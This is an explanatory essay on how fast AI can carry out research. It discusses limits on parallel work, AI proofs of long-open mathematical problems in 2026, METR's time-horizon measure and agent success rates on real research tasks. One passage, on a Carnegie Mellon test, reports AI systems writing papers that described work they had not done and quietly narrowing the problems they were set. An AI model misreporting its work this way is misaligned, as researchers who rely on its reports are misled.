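Economists usually allow for the difficulty of sharing research with a formula like this one from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The constant α sets the overall productivity of research, and β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the pace takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if it is 0.5. If the 900-fold increase in the interviews is treated as 900 times as many researchers, speed-ups of 2 to 20 correspond to a λ between about 0.1 and 0.44.

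The formula sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. Even with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster. This is partly why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* can arrive at a figure of more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. The paper also mentions a more cautious version, in which AI researchers do the easily divided tasks first, so λ falls as their number grows.

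Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there must be a limit at any given time to how fast R&D can progress, however many researchers work on it. In Trammell's example, engineers at a factory that makes robots can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join the team, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulation of the production line, for instance, would let the engineers test many changes at once.

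He calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000 on one problem. Adding nine million more would not increase its useful effort, while a tool that let it coordinate 20,000 would double it.

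Trammell applies the model to AI research, where automation could start a feedback loop. Better algorithms would let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it makes no difference, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
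- If it rises more slowly than the supply of research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still takes off, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, but that automation could reverse this. He expects the ceiling to rise sharply when AI replaces human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others know and read all their notes and code. This would also make handovers easier, which weakens the case for long, unbroken work. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics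 than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed.

He proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the difficulty of sharing work from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find over time. If 1,000 agents got no further in a week than 100, the extra 900 would be duplicating work or getting in the way. The researchers would then improve the tools for coordinating agents and repeat the test to see how far the ceiling moved.

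Past improvements to NanoGPT could provide a second measurement. If most of them work just as well in any order, different people could have found them at the same time. If each works only on top of earlier ones, people probably had to find them one after another. Either result would apply most directly to problems with quick tests. A NanoGPT training run can take minutes, so a group of agents could run hundreds of rounds of tests in a week, while chemists who have to make and measure a new material might not finish one round in that time.

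## What AI proofs of old mathematical problems show about research time

When a problem in pure mathematics stays open for decades, people lack either an idea or the theory that would lead to one. In 2026 AI models solved many such problems. The running times that are public range from hours to weeks.

### From unit distances to the zeta function

The run of AI proofs began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, among a large number of points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He knew of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The disproof shows that some arrangements do much better. The newsletter Understanding AI calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous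 problem that a language model resolved.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can be reversed if its determinant is the same everywhere and not zero. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that it had passed a check in Lean by the next morning.

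Both results are disproofs, which need only one good construction, but a result in August had to cover infinitely many cases. It came out of a failed attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which its output is zero. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Nobody had been able to prove this, but mathematicians had gradually shown that at least 41.6% of those zeros do.

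Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he sent messages such as "keep going". Two of the copies developed the main ideas, 13 fed them suggestions, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The other 30 looked for new ideas and found nothing usable, though nobody could have known beforehand which copies would fail.

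Claude's method starts with a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then uses an inequality to bound the number of independent parts from a sum and a sum of squares. In the simplest inequality of this type, if a list of numbers adds up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them are not zero. Anthropic's mathematicians think the important step is treating the positive and negative parts together.

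They studied the proof, two outside specialists examined it, and Claude helped write a version that Lean accepted. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, the Oxford mathematician who improved on Zhang's result about primes, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. He saw no way for the approach to reach the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would leave room for a vanishingly small share off it.

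OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians proposed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that loops can cover almost any network of points joined by lines so that each line belongs to exactly two loops. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces cover each edge twice. In its published prompt, the company told the model to use up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, though the actual running time may have been different. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the proof is short and combines methods that people had already tried.

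In October OpenAI released 706 results at once. That month its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day.

A short run can involve a lot of work when many agents run at once. Sixty agents running for a day and a half add up to 2,160 agent-hours, about one person's working hours for a year. On Navier–Stokes, 10,000 copies running for 88 hours would come to 880,000 agent-hours, or some 440 working years. Not every agent will have run the whole time, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's. Hard problems may still need a great deal of thought, but the short running times suggest that it doesn't have to be spread over years.

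### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that Alpöge's timeline, given in a four-page note accompanying the proof, runs from 6 October to 16 November. It ends with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a whole family of related functions.

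The starting point was an argument that OpenAI had just published. Most readers had little reason to study it, because another method already gave a stronger result. Alpöge recognised the argument as a version of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method with one ingredient missing. Stepanov, a Soviet mathematician, had proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

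Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind can exist. Stepanov builds a function that is zero many times over at each of those points, in the way that x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with this repetition, so if it is zero 20 times over at each point, there can be at most 50 points. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the limit strong. Stepanov produced it using derivatives from calculus, but whole numbers have nothing that works in quite the same way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes this as the gap Alpöge needed to fill.

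Alpöge and Claude filled it with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Each lift imitates one more unit of multiplicity. Claude worked out that an argument dealing with primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge says he steered the work to the right setting and Claude then far outpaced him, in areas where he is not an expert.

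The chain gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, sets out the remaining steps. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum past that limit, so there are no zeros there. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

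Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a written explanation. Checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers compared his theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof within five days in about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That is more than 200 times shorter, so the original length is very weak evidence of how deep the argument is.

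The table summarises the three results for which both the AI's time and the human part are known.

| Result | Age of the problem | AI's work | People's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture | About 50 years | Up to 64 agents, told to spend at least 8 hours | Chose the problem and wrote the prompt | Short enough for mathematicians to read |
| Bound on zeta zeros | Decades of smaller improvements | About 60 agents for a day and a half, after a failed first session | Set the task and encouraged the model | Lean and four mathematicians |
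| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Claude, over about six weeks | One mathematician chose the approach and guided the work | Lean and several independent checkers |

The six weeks do not include Alpöge's preparation. As a student, he secretly planned to take on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared him to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Wiles's eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem do not include his training either, so comparing them with the six weeks is fairer than it first looks.

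Anthropic had also failed at the problem in August. By November it may have had a better model, OpenAI had published the argument that Alpöge started from, and a number theorist was directing the work instead of a non-mathematician encouraging it. Because these changes coincided, the outcome doesn't show how much each contributed. If the guidance mattered most, other fields would also need experts who are unusually good at judging which ideas to combine, and such experts are rare.

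The Riemann proof is better evidence about serial depth than about continuity. Its steps had to happen in order: OpenAI's argument, then Alpöge's analogy, then the chain of lifts. But the steps were days or weeks apart, while Wiles had to wait about five years for the method that Flach developed. One person did stay on the problem throughout, and Alpöge mentions all-nighters, but six weeks of continuous work is a much smaller requirement than ten years.

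### Masullo's twelve years

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, another manuscript on the same problem appeared. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost 12 years, without using AI, on a proof of an even broader version of the hypothesis. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on his blog. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that it was "so far looking good".

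Masullo had not wanted to release the draft. He said it was in no state to circulate, and he had expected to spend about another year improving it. *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that page 522 contains a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems with the argument.

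The draft is still incomplete. According to a summary by the mathematician John Baez, cited in 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (25 November 2026), one key calculation may be wrong, another conclusion doesn't follow from what comes before it, and the central theorem is missing. Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing heavy revision. AI reviews of this kind need some caution because chatbots often present easily fixed errors as serious ones, as the number theorist Frank Calegari points out on his blog.

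Dividing 12 years by six weeks gives a speed-up of about 100, but the figure is meaningless while one of the two proofs is unfinished. The draft can't show that a person could have proved the hypothesis in 12 years, or that 12 years were necessary. It is more useful as a rare public example of someone working alone on a problem for years, with the outcome still unknown.

The time spent checking proofs is a better comparison. Conrad had read Masullo's draft for months and hoped the argument would hold, while other mathematicians using AI models reported possible faults within hours. Alpöge's proof was confirmed within a day. If Masullo repairs his draft, a Lean version would settle whether it is right without another year of expert reading, though somebody would first have to write that version.

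### How new the ideas were

The cycle double cover proof contains little that is new. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks the problem's reputation for difficulty had kept people away, and he expects that more problems thought to be hard will have easy solutions. The Riemann hypothesis had an even stronger reputation for difficulty, and most serious mathematicians would not work on it directly for fear of wasting their careers.

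A problem's age therefore overstates how much work people have done on it. If ten people each spend six months on a problem that stays open for a century, it gets only five years of work. Part of the time AI saved was time when people weren't trying to solve the problem. The models had picked up some of people's caution about such problems from human writing. Claude was sceptical that it could make progress on the zeta function until Sumner encouraged it, and OpenAI prompted its model not to dismiss the cycle problem just because it was unsolved.

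For the zeta bound, Claude combined results that specialists already knew. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeta function's zeros are spaced, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians later removed that condition, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic's first account left out one of those mathematicians, Aryan, but added the credit three days later. The last of the papers Claude drew on appeared only in the past few years, so this combination had not been possible for long. Without Claude, people might have found it within a few years or missed it for decades.

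The age of the newest ingredient in a proof is more useful to a forecaster than the age of the problem, because it shows how long the solution has been within reach. An 80-year-old problem may have become solvable only last year, in which case a fast AI could not have solved it when it was first posed without also developing the missing theory.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the zeros lie within a fixed strip around the line. He told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. At first glance, he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients", and he called it several orders of magnitude more shocking. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the November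 proof was new theory and how much was existing technique.

In March, Terence Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. What mathematicians have mapped of the proof so far looks more like a connection. It draws on theta lifts, the theory that links symmetric functions to equations, and Iwasawa theory, where Wiles had found part of his repair. Mathematicians developed all three over many decades. Using √X lifts to imitate multiplicity may be a new concept, but that will take longer to judge.

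If that reading holds, the 2026 results show that AI can shorten the time between the development of mathematical tools and their combination into proofs, even for the hardest problems. They are weaker evidence about how quickly AI could have built the tools. Training a model only on mathematics published before 1960 and asking it to develop the later theory would test this more directly.

### Why other research may go more slowly

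Claude could work through 650 failed ideas because testing them needed only computing. If each had needed a two-month experiment, testing them one after another would have taken 108 years. A laboratory that ran 100 at a time would have needed seven rounds, or 14 months.

Mathematicians had also stated every one of these problems precisely, so it was clear what would count as a solution. In many sciences, researchers spend part of the decades working out what to ask. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in July that questions posed by machines were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false." The zeta bound is a small counterexample, because Claude set aside the problem it had been given and made progress on a related one. Sutherland took this as a sign that AI can do research, not only solve the problems it is given, though the related problem was also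 an old one.

Companies publicise successes far more often than failures, so a forecaster rarely knows how many attempts a success took. OpenAI's 706 results would represent a success rate of 71% if its models had tried 1,000 problems, but only 1.4% if they had tried 50,000. Until November, a sceptic could also say that the famous problems AI had solved happened to be easy for it.

The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss this way, because people had named it in advance as a test. Thezvi notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, and that Tao had suggested 2050 35 days earlier. Professional-level forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year. All these forecasts were much too pessimistic about the speed of progress, which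 is a reason to rely less on a problem's reputation when predicting how long it will stay unsolved.

The reported times still reflect some selection, because experts who can see which problem has come within reach will choose that one and report a short time. Alpöge, for example, writes that one of OpenAI's earlier results made him realise that Navier–Stokes was about to be solved, and that another led him to start on Riemann. The average time for a problem picked at random from a list of old ones could be far longer.

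### Proof without understanding

Mathematicians want a proof to show them why a statement is true, and nearly all of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, said they now know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is". The counterexample that settled the Jacobian conjecture left a similar but smaller gap in understanding. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, could confirm that the counterexample worked but still wanted to "be able to tell a story" about it.

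Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He argued that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He compared Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf so that everyone can begin to read it. A commenter on his post added that mathematicians accept the vast, human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of it. However, the people who wrote each part of that proof understood their part at the time.

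Reading the book will take months or years. The day after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide written with three AI models, and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. It explains how the hypothesis follows from the central inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright. Many news reports said Alpöge also had a 250,000-page explanation, but he later said the figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and admitted that the code was "full of garbage". He expects much of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

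The speed-up from AI therefore depends on the milestone. Alpöge and Claude took six weeks to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which immediately made unconditional every theorem that mathematicians had proved by assuming it. Number theorists have only started learning to use the new ideas on other problems, and it may take a generation before they can do so widely. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards its prize.

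How much the delay in understanding slows later discoveries depends on who makes them. People have to learn the theta-lift idea before they can build on it, but an AI model can work from the Lean code straight away, as Claude did when it helped to shorten the proof. Alpöge's own start on the problem combined the two, since an AI produced an argument and a person saw what it resembled. Hindustan Times points out that in medicine or materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain. Researchers there may have to understand an AI's idea before they will spend years and millions of dollars testing it.

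## Judging how long a piece of research AI can carry through

The proofs of 2026 are all successes, and a mathematician steered the most famous one. A forecaster also needs to know how much research an AI model can finish alone on tasks that nobody chose to suit it. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

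### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
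2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

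Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Then k is about 0.86, and the curve gives these predictions:

| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 50% |
| 160 hours (a month) | 23% |
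| 2,000 hours (a year) | 3% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 12 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

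The professionals don't know the project when they start a task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task. A long debugging job is a single long task if each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

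### The latest values

In March 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and growth then sped up. Early in 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being under 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why her guess now looked too low.

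METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

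The exact length is uncertain. METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single value. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too.

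### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a broader ranking in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts given time t on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures as well as people do. A one-hour AGI would have to do well in exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to found companies and make scientific discoveries. Ngo extended the idea to groups, so an AI could be compared with a team such as a hundred experts working together for a year.

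METR measures success on software-related tasks scored by computer, while Ngo requires a model to beat experts at most kinds of mental work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a one-week horizon in software might be only a one-hour AGI, or less. Models have also made mathematical discoveries, which Ngo classed as one-month work, before meeting his standard for shorter times in many other fields. A single value of t is a poor description of systems this uneven, so a forecaster should look for a horizon measured on work like the project being forecast.

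Ngo expected a one-year AGI to beat people at nearly everything, because most longer projects break down into parts that take less than a year. If he is right, AI doesn't need a ten-year horizon to do ten years of research.

### Extrapolating from days to years

The table shows how long the 50% horizon would take to grow from 40 hours if it kept doubling at the recent pace or at the older one.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
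|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (160 hours) | 7 months | 14 months |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 2.7 years | 5.2 years |

Errors in today's value hardly affect the dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves every date in the faster column by about four months. The dates depend much more on whether the trend continues and whether it means the same thing for longer tasks.

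METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, because a computer can give the reward in those fields. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A year of research usually includes such work.

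The time a task takes a person may also be a poor scale for AI ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, where each step is the same size. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take little new skill, while going from one-year to two-year tasks may take a lot, or the reverse. A straight line on METR's chart shows that task length has grown regularly, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the next doubling will be.

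Long tasks are also hard to measure. To time a one-year task, METR would have to pay several people for a year each, and by the end they would know far more than when they started. According to AI Productivity, Cotra expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 but thought the concept "starts to break down" at that length.

Extra time may help an AI agent less than it helps a person. METR compared AI models from 2024 with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research tasks. Every agent did better than the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts overtook the best agent, and they kept improving quickly when they had longer. Those models are long out of date, but anyone who extrapolates to research lasting years is assuming that their successors can keep turning extra time into progress.

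### Results on real research

OpenAI measures its agents on work its own researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of its categories are broader than others.

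| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The rise since March may not be entirely due to better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. Success would rise even with the same model if they learned which jobs agents do well, but the figures would understate the improvement if they chose more ambitious tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cites an earlier OpenAI report, which found that over six months people had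 stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

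A success rate of 46% on tasks that take two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that METR's tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap between real tasks and METR's tests at 80% success. He estimates the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing.

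Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, so the same work can be a ten-hour task for METR and a one-hour task at OpenAI. The rest of the gap probably arises because real work is messier than a test with clear instructions. Naam's comparison also relies on horizons that were predicted from general benchmark scores and that METR hadn't measured directly. For a forecaster, the company figures are the better guide to handing over ordinary research tasks, while METR's are better for work with a precise goal and an automatic test.

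Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. In October, six models attempted 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). By November the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model had met the employee standard on any task.

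A model can score 82% on average and still finish nothing properly, because missing one essential requirement can make a piece of work useless. If a report has ten essential requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings, weaknesses that more working time wouldn't obviously fix. METR's new judgment tasks had similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

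Carnegie Mellon University ran a test closer to the natural sciences. Inc. Russia reports that ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in computational chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and quantum computing. Each of nine AI systems wrote a paper on every problem, with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed on scientific honesty, most often because they described work the system hadn't done. In 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without saying so.

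The exact scores call for some caution because GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and was also one of the nine systems, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Running for longer didn't seem to help. GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours per problem, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is a weaker model, and a fairer test would give the same model different amounts of time.

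### How a model can fail such tasks and prove a conjecture

OpenAI's success rates are averages over every task its researchers gave the AI, while a famous proof is the best result from a huge number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof each time it tries. If it submits its first attempt, it will almost certainly fail. If a computer can check every attempt, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one correct proof, and 5,000 give more than 99%. The same method works for a research plan or a graphic only if there is a reliable way to pick out the good one. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that biomedicine also lacks the cheap checks that let AI make progress on old mathematical problems.

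The same difference appears within software. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* summarises a forecaster's estimate that horizons are at least 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's usual tasks. The forecaster had expected them to be only four times longer. On easily checked tasks like these, an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting the program until it passes.

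A conjecture also states the goal exactly, while an employee often has to work out what a colleague wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at understanding what the user wanted. This is one person's judgment combined with feedback from other users, but it fits Epoch AI's results, in which Astra scored 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

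### Cutting long research into short pieces

An AI with a short horizon could still complete long research if someone, or the AI itself, divided the work into short enough pieces. The research non-profit Ought began testing this idea on people in 2018, under the name factored cognition. It tested whether a group could solve a complex problem when each member worked for only a few minutes and saw only a small part of it.

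In one experiment, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes and then left the code and some notes for a stranger. Groups could solve some puzzles this way, but reading the notes takes time out of every turn. If reading takes four of the ten minutes, an hour's useful work needs ten people instead of six. If a puzzle takes more than ten minutes to understand, adding people doesn't help unless someone can divide the work of understanding it too.

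Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later experiment on short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The groups caught some false claims because a step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments only a few steps long.

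These experiments show that small pieces can be hard to judge without the whole. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the participants had little training and the developers were still working out the instructions. Copies of one model might apply a standard more consistently, but Trammell's limits on parallel research would still constrain them.

AI agents already work on long tasks, such as those lasting a week, in a series of shorter sessions. The same model works in each session, relying on notes from earlier ones. This is because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the software running the agent typically has the model write a summary, then starts a new session with that summary and any saved files.

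How well this works depends on what the notes need to record. They can preserve a program, its tests or a partly finished Lean proof exactly, and the next session can run these to see what still fails. A sense of why an approach went wrong is harder to write down. Wiles repaired his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. An agent could do the same only if its notes described the abandoned approach in enough detail and it went back to them in a later session. Agents can at least save every failed attempt in full. Zitnik and colleagues suggest a similar record for biology that links each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it.

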